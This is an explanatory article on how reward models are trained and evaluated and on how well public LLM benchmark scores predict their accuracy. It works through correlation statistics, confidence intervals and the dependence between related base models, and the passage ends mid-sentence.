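# Predicting reward-model performance from public LLM benchmarks: statistical relations and their limits

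## What is a reward model, and why predict its accuracy in advance?

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score answers. It takes a question and one answer and returns a number, which should be higher the better people would judge the answer to be. Reward models came into wide use with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first release of ChatGPT. They are most important when the quality of an answer depends on judgement and no program can check it.

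Developers make a reward model by further training an existing language model, and dozens of suitable language models are free to download. Some produce much more accurate reward models than others, but the only sure way to identify them is to train a reward model from each. Most of the candidates have published scores on general tests in areas such as knowledge and coding. If those scores predicted reward-model accuracy well enough, a developer could use them to choose a language model and train only one reward model.

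### Where the reward model sits

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. A pretrained model has only learned to predict text, so it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert gave the pretrained version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009.

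In the second step, people look at a prompt with two or more answers and mark which they prefer. Each judgement becomes a record of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Developers train the reward model on these records.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The instruction-following model, now called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much. The reward model replaces human raters here because they could not score so many answers. Developers care about the reward model's accuracy because the policy learns from wrong scores as well as right ones.

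### From next-word prediction to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers turn each token into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which encodes the token in the context of the text before it. In ordinary use, a final layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next.

To make a reward model, developers replace that final layer with a much smaller linear layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products to get the score. It uses only the last token's hidden state, because only at that position has the network processed the prompt and the whole answer. Lambert's sample code defines the new layer in a single line and keeps the rest of the original network unchanged. Training then adjusts the new layer and the rest of the network together.

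Because of this architecture, we should expect the starting model to matter. The final layer only computes a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers, which cannot by itself detect a bug in a program or a false date in a history answer. The layers below must already encode such errors or learn to encode them during a training run far smaller than pretraining.

The base model is the model from which reward-model training starts. The term can also mean a model with no training beyond pretraining, which is more clearly called a "pretrained-only checkpoint". A base model in the first sense has usually had instruction training already. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 candidates, all of which were chat models.

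### Training on pairs and training on ratings

The most common training method rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Suppose the reward model scores answers A and B to the same prompt, and let d be A's score minus B's. The Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer A is

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, d is 1 and P is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

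Training needs a measure of error, called a loss, and for this method it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred)

If people chose A in the example, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If they chose B, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Each training step changes the weights to lower the average loss. A pair that the model ranks in the wrong order has a stronger effect than one it ranks correctly. In the example, the loss changes at a rate of 0.73 per unit of score gap if people chose B, and 0.27 if they chose A.

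The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73, so the absolute level of a score has no fixed meaning. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the loss. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another.

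Regression training avoids this by using ratings in place of choices. For the HelpSteer2 dataset, Wang and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA, had at least three people rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dataset holds 10,681 prompts with two answers each. The linear layer now has five outputs, one per attribute, and the loss is the average squared difference between prediction and rating:

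loss = average of (predicted rating − human rating)²

Suppose the predictions for an answer are 3.2, 3.5, 3.8, 2 and 2, and the human ratings are 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.25, 0.04, 0 and 0, and the loss is their mean, about 0.07. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate output for verbosity helps the model tell a long answer from a good one, which is harder to learn from choices alone because people often prefer the longer answer.

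Five ratings still have to become one score before anyone can rank answers with them. Wang and colleagues use a weighted sum:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The answer above gets 2.08 + 2.80 + 1.71 = 6.59. A rival with predicted ratings of 3.6, 2.5 and 3.9 on the same three attributes is rated more helpful but gets only about 6.10, because correctness carries the most weight. The team chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad on the prompts of RewardBench, the standard test of reward models, so a RewardBench result computed with them would somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. Ahrabian and colleagues were more careful and used a separate validation set. For each base model, they searched a grid of weights, including negative ones, for the combination that ordered the most pairs correctly on that set.

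### Measuring a reward model's accuracy

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, consists of 2,985 prompts, each with one good and one bad answer. The reward model scores each answer separately, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the good answer higher. Random guessing would give 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones. The good answer must score higher than all three, so random guessing would give 25%.

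| Test | Part | Prompts | Good answer against bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer against a much weaker one's |
| | Chat Hard | 456 | An answer that follows the instruction against one that only looks as if it does |
| | Safety | 740 | Refusing a dangerous request, or answering a harmless one that merely sounds dangerous |
| | Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a version with an error |
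| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | An accurate answer against answers with factual errors, often subtle ones |
| | Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys an exact constraint against answers that break it |
| | Math | 183 | A correct solution against incorrect ones |
| | Safety | 450 | Declining an unsuitable request against complying with it |
| | Focus | 495 | An answer to the question against answers to slightly different questions |
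| | Ties | 102 | Several equally right answers against wrong ones |

For example, one item from RewardBench 2 gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The good answer concludes that it is "acute scalene", while the three bad ones use similar language and are of similar length but conclude that it is "obtuse". In another item, the user asks for an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only one of the four answers complies.

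The Ties part works differently because a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. It should also leave a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones, so that a policy trained with it does not learn to say "red" every time.

Picking the best of four answers is harder than picking the better of two. Suppose a reward model ranks the good answer above any single bad one 80% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the good answer above all three bad ones only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Real comparisons are not independent, but Malik and colleagues did find that leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on the new test than on the first RewardBench. Part of that drop may come from the different questions. About 70% of the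 new test's prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, while the first RewardBench took its prompts largely from existing tests.

Both tests average the scores of their parts, so a small part counts as much as a large one. RewardBench's 358 Chat pairs, for example, have the same weight as its 1,431 Reasoning pairs. The original RewardBench score also included some older preference datasets at half weight, which many later papers leave out. This is why the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B has a score of 89.0 in one paper and 90.8 in another, even though both scores come from the same results. A gap of a point or two between papers may reflect only this difference in scoring.

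RewardBench's labels look sound. Ahrabian and colleagues took 50 of the pairs that their ten best reward models most often got wrong and had three doctoral students judge each one. The majority verdict matched the official label for 98% of the pairs.

### What public benchmarks measure instead

A public benchmark tests what a language model produces, whereas RewardBench tests how a reward model scores what others have produced. A mathematics benchmark would check whether the model itself works out that the triangle is acute. The main kinds differ in what the model has to do and in who or what marks the result:

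- **Knowledge.** MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. A question in its style would be which part of a cell releases most of its energy, with the nucleus, the ribosome, the mitochondrion and the cell wall as options. The mark is the share of correct choices.
- **Instruction following.** IFEval uses instructions that a simple program can check, for instance to write a product description of at least 300 words without a single comma.
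- **Coding.** In HumanEval+ the model completes short Python functions, such as one that reports whether any two numbers in a list lie closer together than a given threshold. The benchmark runs the code against a battery of tests.
- **Safety.** ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. An item in its style might be a sentence about immigrants that contains no insult but implies that they are all criminals, and the model has to classify it.
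- **Open-ended chat.** AlpacaEval includes everyday requests such as "How do I wrap a present neatly?", and another language model compares the answer with a reference.

A model that does well on such items will not necessarily make a good judge. Researchers use two measures of correlation to test whether it tends to. Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line on a plot of benchmark score against reward-model accuracy, with one point for each base model. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and around 0 if there is no straight-line trend. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks instead of scores, so it measures only how far the two orderings agree.

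Suppose four base models score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a benchmark, and the reward models built on them reach 70%, 72%, 74% and 90% accuracy. Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is identical, but Pearson correlation is only 0.88 because the last model is well above the line through the other three. If the last two models swapped accuracies, Spearman correlation would still be 0.8, which most people would call strong. But a developer who picked the model with the top benchmark score would get 74% accuracy instead of 90%.

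### The cost of finding out by training

Ahrabian and colleagues report that their experiments on 40 base models took about 4,500 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). That is more than three weeks of continuous running on their eight-processor server. They trained each model by both methods and tried ten learning rates (the setting that controls how large each adjustment is) for each method, about 800 training runs in total.

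The search would have taken more compute with larger models or more data. The largest base model had 10.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), because nothing bigger would fit on the hardware, and the training data came to roughly ten thousand pairs of answers. One of the two collections that Malik and colleagues used for their own reward models has 270,000 pairs, so a search of the same breadth on that collection could take more than twenty times as much compute.

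Published benchmark scores, by contrast, are free to look up. They would be useful even without identifying the single best candidate. If they reliably narrowed forty candidates to five that included the best one, training time would fall by seven-eighths, from over three weeks on that server to about three days.

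## How much does the base model change a reward model's accuracy?

The choice of base model affects a reward model's accuracy enough to make predicting it worthwhile, even when the base models are similar in size and the reward models are trained on identical data. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 base models, the most accurate reward model in each size group scored 3 to 14 points higher on RewardBench than the one built on Meta's Llama. They used Llama as the reference because it was the usual choice. In December 2024, about half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard were built on Llama 3 models. In the 14-point case, however, the Llama reward model had hardly learned the task.

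### Forty base models, one small dataset

The 40 chat models came from ten publishers, including Google, Alibaba and Microsoft, and ranged from 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. (The "8B" in a name such as Llama 3.1 8B means approximately 8 billion parameters.) The models date from September 2023 to December 2024, so a developer choosing today has newer candidates.

The team trained every model on the same HelpSteer2 prompts and answers, once by the Bradley–Terry method on people's choices and once by regression on their ratings. Because the data were identical, any difference in accuracy must come from the base model or from training settings that happened to suit it. The separate learning-rate search for each model reduces the effect of the settings. In the Bradley–Terry runs, the team also saved a copy of the reward model every 20 training steps and kept the one that did best on a validation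 set, so a model that peaked early was not judged on a later, worse copy.

The target was RewardBench, whose labels had held up well in the team's own check of 50 hard pairs. The results give one score for each base model and method, with no error range. A rough calculation puts the standard error of a score near 80 at about 0.8 points from the limited number of questions alone. Training the same model again could move the score further. A difference of one or two points between base models therefore means little.

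### Gains over Llama in three size groups

For each size group, the table compares the reward model built on Llama with the most accurate one. Guessing would give a score of 50.

| Parameters | Training method | Built on Llama | Most accurate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Regression | 67.8 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 78.6 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) | 10.8 |
| | Bradley–Terry | 55.6 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 69.9 (Gemma 2 2B) | 14.3 |
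| 3 to 6 billion | Regression | 77.7 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 80.8 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 3.1 |
| | Bradley–Terry | 56.9 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 70.5 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 13.6 |
| Over 6 billion | Regression | 83.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 88.1 (Gemma 2 9B) | 4.9 |
| | Bradley–Terry | 68.7 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 76.1 (Qwen2.5 7B) | 7.4 |

Ahrabian and colleagues describe the gains as "3% to 14%", but these are percentage points. The rise from 55.6 to 69.9 is a relative increase of 26%.

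That step is also the least informative of the six. Llama 3.2 1B scored between 51 and 58 on all four parts of RewardBench, which is close to guessing, so almost any reward model that had learned something would have beaten it by a wide margin. Gemma 2 2B is also twice its size. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is closer in size, beat it by 11.0 points. Llama 3.2 1B can do better with different training. It scored 67.8 when trained by regression on the same answers, and a different team later reached 89.9 with it by using the Bradley–Terry method on a far larger dataset, described below. The Bradley–Terry gains in the two smaller groups thus partly reflect how badly this training recipe worked for the small Llama models.

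The regression gains are more trustworthy and still large enough to matter. Going from 83.2 to 88.1 means the reward model puts about 29% fewer pairs in the wrong order.

In the middle group, the overall gain of 3.1 points from Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen2.5 3B came entirely from Reasoning, where the score rose from 59.3 to 85.3. Llama gave the better reward model on the other three parts of RewardBench, by 2.6 points on Chat, 5.2 on Chat Hard and 5.7 on Safety. A developer who mainly needed a reward model for safety would have done better to keep Llama.

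Comparing the best model with a random pick, rather than with Llama, gives a better estimate of how much a good prediction would help. If a developer picked one of the 21 models with over 6 billion parameters at random and used regression, the average score would be 80.4, which is 7.7 points below the best, and the lowest possible score would be 72.2. For models under 3 billion, the average is 66.2, which is 12.4 points below the best in that group. The seven models in between all did about equally well, averaging 77.6, so a perfect prediction would gain only about 3 points.

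### Size does not settle the matter

Larger base models give better reward models on average. Under regression, the averages for the three size groups are 66.2, 77.6 and 80.4, from smallest to largest. The effect can be strong within a single family. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 scored 59.0, 78.6, 80.8 and 86.5 with base models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively.

Across model families, a larger base model often doesn't produce a more accurate reward model. Gemma 2 2B and Yi-1.5 6B both scored 78.0 overall under regression, although Yi has more than twice as many parameters. Yi was 6.6 points better on Chat Hard, while Gemma was between 2 and 3 points better on Safety and Reasoning.

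A base model's generation can matter as much as its size. Alibaba released three Qwen chat models of about 7 billion parameters during 2024, and the reward models built on them scored 75.2, 81.0 and 86.5 in order of release. The reward model built on Qwen2.5 1.5B, from the newest generation, also scored higher than the one built on the oldest 7-billion-parameter model, which is about five times as large. Size predicted scores even less under Bradley–Terry training, where the size groups averaged 61.0, 60.7 and 64.1.

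### The best base model depends on the subject

Malik and colleagues compared fewer base models but varied more of the training settings. They trained 120 Bradley–Terry reward models, varying the base model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and tested them on RewardBench 2. The preference data came from the Tulu collection (270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o), the Skywork collection (80,000 pairs), or both. Most of the early runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute fine-tuned on example answers.

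The next table gives results for five of their base models with both collections combined. Each column shows the best reward model from several runs. Guessing would score 25 on every part except Ties.

| Part of the test | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu 3 70B SFT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 73.3 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
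| Precise instructions | 38.8 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | 57.9 | 61.7 | 71.6 | 67.8 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 89.8 | 89.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| Focus | 88.9 | 90.7 | 81.4 | 77.8 | 86.5 |
| Ties | 60.6 | 76.4 | 87.6 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| Average | 68.2 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 76.1 |

The average scores of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B differ by only half a point, but the gaps in individual categories are much larger. Qwen leads by 9.9 points on math and 11.2 on Ties, while Llama leads by 9.8 on safety and 9.3 on Focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question. A developer who knew only the average could easily pick the worse model for their task.

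Math is the most striking case, because the reward model built on Qwen 7B scored higher than those built on two models with ten times as many parameters. Malik and colleagues point out that Qwen's chat models are also strong at math. Out of 183 math questions, the scores correspond to 131 right for Qwen 7B, 128 for Llama 70B and 124 for Tulu 70B. A three-question lead could easily be luck, so it is safer to conclude that a 7-billion-parameter model matched a 70-billion-parameter one on math. The gap to Llama 8B, which got 113 right, is more substantial.

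Even that gap depends on the training. With the Tulu pairs alone, Qwen's best reward model scored 64.5 on math, about level with Llama 8B's 63.9. That model had trained on the pairs twice. Changing this routine setting to a single pass raised the math score by six points, to 70.5, though it slightly lowered the overall average.

On Factuality, size seems to matter more. Both 70-billion-parameter models scored about 81, while the three smaller models in the table all scored below 75. Larger models tend to store more facts, which would explain the gap if a model needs the correct fact to detect a subtle error.

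Uneven tuning could distort these comparisons, since a base model with more training runs has more chances to score well by luck. Tulu 3 8B SFT received the most tuning and still came last, so its real deficit is, if anything, larger than the measured one. Malik and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter models only with settings that had worked on smaller models, so a fuller search might raise their scores.

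A more serious limit is that the experiment covers only two families of pretrained models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the Tulu models descend from Llama 3.1. It can show that the base model matters for a given subject, but two families are too few independent cases to show which property of a base model is responsible.

### Base models that also read images

The same trade-off appears among reward models that handle both images and text, for example to judge which of two descriptions of a photograph is accurate. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared eight base models from the Intern-VL and Qwen-VL families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their default training set has about 200,000 preference pairs. The table shows six of the eight models.

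| Base model | Average on three image-and-text tests | RewardBench (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-VL3 1B | 62.9 | 68.3 |
| Intern-VL3 2B | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Intern-VL3 8B | 72.1 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80.2 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 81.1 | 83.4 |

The Qwen models scored higher on the image tests and the Intern models on the text tests. On MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, an image test, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 93.5 and Intern-VL3 8B scored 83.7. On RewardBench, a text test, they scored 75.8 and 84.0. Even the smallest Qwen model in the table had a higher average on the image tests than the largest Intern model.

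Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger base model brings only limited gains, and they recommend models under 10 billion parameters when computing power is scarce. Their results support this for images, where going from 2 to 8 billion parameters added less than a point for Intern-VL3. The conclusion is too strong for text, where the same increase added 8.9 points on RewardBench and going from 7 to 32 billion added 7.6 for Qwen2.5-VL.

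The gaps between the two families narrowed when the team trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Intern-VL3 8B on a mix of seven datasets, four of them text-only, with 2.8 million pairs in all. The difference fell from 9.8 points to 2.8 on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench and from 8.2 to 5.1 on RewardBench. Some of the base model's apparent weakness may therefore be due to a lack of suitable training data. Two text-only Qwen models, trained on the same text pairs as Qwen2.5-VL 7B, gave more accurate reward models on the text tests, so a text-only base model might still be better for a reward model that only needs to judge text.

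### Larger datasets and larger models

Ahrabian and colleagues name their small dataset as a limitation, since some base models might behave differently with more data. They trained on about ten thousand pairs, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used 26 million to train seven base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families by the Bradley–Terry method. Llama 3.2 1B scored 89.9 on RewardBench when trained on this larger dataset, compared with 55.6 when trained on HelpSteer2.

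Differences between base models remained even at this scale. On RewardBench 2, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1 and the one built on Qwen3 8B scored 78.2. Most of that gap comes from precise instructions, where Llama led by 17 points, and Ties, where it led by 8. On math, it led by less than a point. The smaller models were much closer, with 74.7 for Llama 3.2 3B and 75.5 for Qwen3 4B. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, Qwen2.5 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B under both training methods, so no family is reliably ahead.

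More and better data can matter more than the choice of base model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2 after training on the 350,000 pairs that Malik and colleagues used, and 84.1 after training on the 26 million. That 11-point difference is about twice the gap between the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models trained on the larger dataset. Liu and colleagues found that their 1.7-billion-parameter reward model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one on five of seven tests. It did not beat the larger model on RewardBench or on RewardBench 2, where it scored 68.3 against 76.5. In an earlier version of their experiment, adding 12 million pairs without careful selection brought almost no improvement.

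The 40-model study also lacks large models. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. They used 15 million pairs of answers from the forum network StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on each test instead of accuracy.

The benefit of size depended on the type of test. On tests with planted errors or polished but irrelevant answers, the loss fell steadily with more training data at every size. On questions with a definite right answer, such as coding and mathematics problems, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. On tests of people's subjective preferences, the team found no trend with size. They suggest that these tests partly reward style, such as longer answers, while style had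 less effect on the scores of their larger reward models.

WorldPM covers only one model family, though, and used the same learning rate for all sizes. The two 70-billion-parameter models in the RewardBench 2 experiments are both based on Llama 3.1, and BaseReward includes only one model above 10 billion parameters. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether large models from different families differ as much as small ones do.

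### Differences that an accuracy score can miss

Two reward models with equal accuracy may still favour different answers. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. The reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A benchmark with good answers mostly from one family would therefore inflate the scores of reward models from that family. RewardBench 2 draws its answers from 20 models, which should reduce this risk.

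The base model can also influence which values a reward model favours. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined how reward models rank words associated with different values. Those built on Llama favoured agency, which includes achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured communion, meaning closeness to and care for others. The researchers found the same difference in the chat models used to build the reward models and in the pretrained checkpoints those chat models came from. When they trained new reward models with different sources and amounts of preference data, they found the difference "surprisingly durable".

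## Which public benchmarks track reward-model accuracy, and why?

Some public benchmarks correlate with reward-model accuracy at 0.8 or above across the 40 base models. This seems to be mainly because most benchmarks, whatever their subject, measure largely the same general ability, which also helps a reward model. Model size also contributes, since larger models tend to score higher on benchmarks and make better reward models, but it probably doesn't explain the whole correlation.

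### The correlations across 40 base models

Ahrabian and colleagues took 33 benchmarks from the technical reports on the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models. The benchmarks cover common sense, reading comprehension, expert knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, and two of them are leaderboard averages that include others on the list. The team also recorded each base model's parameter count and pretraining token count. They then correlated every measure with the reward models' RewardBench scores, overall and for each of the benchmark's four parts.

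Some benchmarks had Pearson and Spearman correlations of 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy. ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference) was the most consistent, beating the other benchmarks across different parts of RewardBench. It asks a model to decide whether a short passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves the question open. An item in this style might pair "The museum opened in 1987 and moved to its present building eleven years later" with "The museum moved in the 1990s", which the passage supports. The people who wrote the statements tried to find ones that the language models of the time would get wrong.

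Ahrabian and colleagues don't explain why ANLI tracks reward-model accuracy so well. One possible reason is that the task resembles a reward model's, since in both the model checks somebody else's text for small errors.

With a correlation of 0.8, a straight-line prediction from the benchmark would account for 64% of the variance in reward-model scores (0.8 squared). Because the overall scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points across the 40 models, the prediction would typically miss by about 4.9 points. That is a large error when the best of the larger base models is only 7.7 points above its group's average.

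The correlations were much weaker for Chat, the part of RewardBench that sets a strong model's answers against a much weaker one's. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that almost every reward model scores about 90–95% there, which leaves little difference to predict. The table shows how much narrower the spread is than on the other parts. Its last column gives the Pearson correlation between the published scores and the logarithm of the parameter count. (With a logarithm, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters counts as the same step as going from 4 to 8 billion.)

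| Part of RewardBench | Lowest score | Highest score | Standard deviation | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.6 | 97.2 | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| Chat Hard | 31.6 | 75.4 | 10.8 | 0.79 |
| Safety | 51.9 | 89.7 | 10.4 | 0.79 |
| Reasoning | 46.2 | 94.3 | 12.3 | 0.64 |
| Overall | 53.9 | 88.1 | 8.2 | 0.79 |

Chat has only 358 pairs, so a score of 93 has a standard error of about 1.3 points, more than half the standard deviation between models. No benchmark can predict differences that come from chance. Most Chat pairs are also too easy to show how well a reward model judges conversation, so a benchmark that correlates weakly with Chat may still predict that ability.

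These scores come from regression training. Under Bradley–Terry training, Chat scores ranged from 51 to 91, so the team's remark about 90–95% can only refer to the regression runs.

### How certain is a correlation of 0.8?

With only 40 models, some correlation could arise by luck. The usual test converts the correlation r and the number of models n into a value called t:

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

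For r = 0.8 and n = 40, t is 0.8 × 6.16 / 0.6, or about 8.2. If there were no real relation, t would fall beyond about ±2.02 only 5% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation beyond about ±0.31. (Ahrabian and colleagues give 0.316 and label it a value of t, but it is a correlation.) Most of their benchmarks exceeded this limit. A correlation of 0.8 is so far above it that the result is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

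Passing this test only shows that the true correlation is unlikely to be zero. A 95% confidence interval is more informative, and the standard way to get one is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 so that the error becomes roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.8, z is 1.10. Its standard error is 1 / √(n − 3), or 0.16, so the interval runs from 0.78 to 1.42. Converting both ends back to correlations gives about 0.65 and 0.89. A benchmark with a measured correlation of 0.8 could thus account for anywhere from 42% to 79% of the variance in reward-model accuracy.

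The real uncertainty is larger, for two reasons. The first is that there are 175 correlations, because each of the 33 benchmarks and two model statistics is compared with an overall score and four part scores. If none of the relations were real, about nine would still pass the 5% test. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required correlation from 0.31 to about 0.54. That threshold rules out a correlation of 0.4 but not one of 0.8.

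The number of comparisons also makes it hard to say which benchmark is best. The top benchmark in a long list probably got there partly by chance, so its true correlation is likely to be a little lower than the measured one. Small gaps between benchmarks are hard to confirm with only 40 models. Suppose one benchmark correlates with reward-model accuracy at 0.85 and another at 0.80, while the two correlate with each other at 0.75. Steiger's test, which compares correlations measured on the same models, gives a value of about 0.9, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. ANLI's good results on several parts of RewardBench count in its favour, but they all come from the same 40 models, so a developer can't assume that it is better than the runners-up.

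### Related models are not independent evidence

The other reason is that the test and the interval both treat the 40 models as independent, and they aren't. They come from only ten publishers, and 11 of them are Alibaba's. Three are successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, which descends from Llama 3.1 8B, and another is Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward models built on these four scored between 80.2 and 84.2, while the whole set ranges from 53.9 to 88.1. The four models share most of their training, so they provide much less evidence than four unrelated models would.

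Other research also finds that related models behave alike. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) used biologists' methods for reconstructing family trees to compare the outputs of 111 open and 45 closed models. The resulting trees largely matched the models' known ancestry, and the similarities between outputs also predicted benchmark scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes when they had the same provider or architecture, or were close in size. More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when their architectures and providers differed.

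Survey statisticians have a rough formula for the information lost when observations come in groups. The design effect is

1 + ρ × (m − 1)

where m is the average group size and ρ (rho) measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 to 1. With 40 models from ten publishers, m is 4. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, and the 40 models would carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. The confidence interval around 0.8 would then widen from 0.65–0.89 to about 0.50–0.93. The value of 0.5 is only an assumption, and statisticians devised the formula for averages and not for correlations, but it shows how much the grouping could matter.

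More careful methods are also less reliable with only ten groups, one per publisher. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the usual correction to work well. With 11 to 20 groups, it puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8–12%.

One remedy is to leave out near-duplicate models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which looked for faulty questions in RewardBench and other tests, chose its 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Another remedy comes from biology and linguistics, where related species and languages cause the same problem. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes Joseph Felsenstein's 1985 method of comparing differences between relatives instead of their raw values.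 For base models, this could mean checking whether the Qwen model that scores higher than its sibling on a benchmark also makes the better reward model, then repeating the comparison in other families. Ahrabian and colleagues made no such adjustment, so their significance test overstates the evidence.

The problem is most serious for a developer considering a model from a new family. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) predicted models' scores on some benchmarks from their scores on others. On most of its datasets, the predictions were worse when the fitting data included no other models from the same family. In one dataset, the measured drop in accuracy was probably too small, because some fine-tuned models stayed in the fitting data when their names didn't show which family they came from.

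### Most benchmarks measure overlapping abilities

A benchmark on one subject can predict how well a reward model judges answers on many other subjects, because a model that scores high on one benchmark usually scores high on most of them.

Researchers measure this overlap with principal component analysis, which replaces many benchmark scores with a few combined scores called components. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. Each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible. If the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, we would need about as many components as benchmarks. Ahrabian and colleagues found that five components accounted for 96.8% of the variance across their full set of more than 30 benchmarks.

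We can work out how strong the first component should be from the correlations between benchmarks. If p benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, its share of the variance is

(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

For 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79, this gives a first component that explains 81% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) studied recent commercial and open models on 12 benchmarks with that average correlation and found that the first component explained 79.4%.

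Ahrabian and colleagues took the idea from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who wanted to predict how models improve with scale without training any. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, they collected the scores of 77 pretrained-only checkpoints on eight benchmarks. The first principal component of these scores explained nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly a weighted average of all eight. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three explained about 97%.

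Ruan and colleagues then connected the components to training compute, the total number of calculations used in training. Within each model family, they found a nearly straight line:

ability = a × log(training compute) + b

The values of a and b differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. But the statistical model uses the same formula for every family to predict performance on a harder task from ability scores. When fitted on models weaker than GPT-3.5, the formula accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, on tasks that take many steps and actions. Simple benchmarks may also predict reward-modelling performance if it draws on the same few abilities.

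Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, simplified the part about families. Fitting a separate slope for every family takes several models from each, and many families have only a few. They assumed instead that additional parameters and training tokens raise each skill at the same rate everywhere, and that families differ only in a constant:

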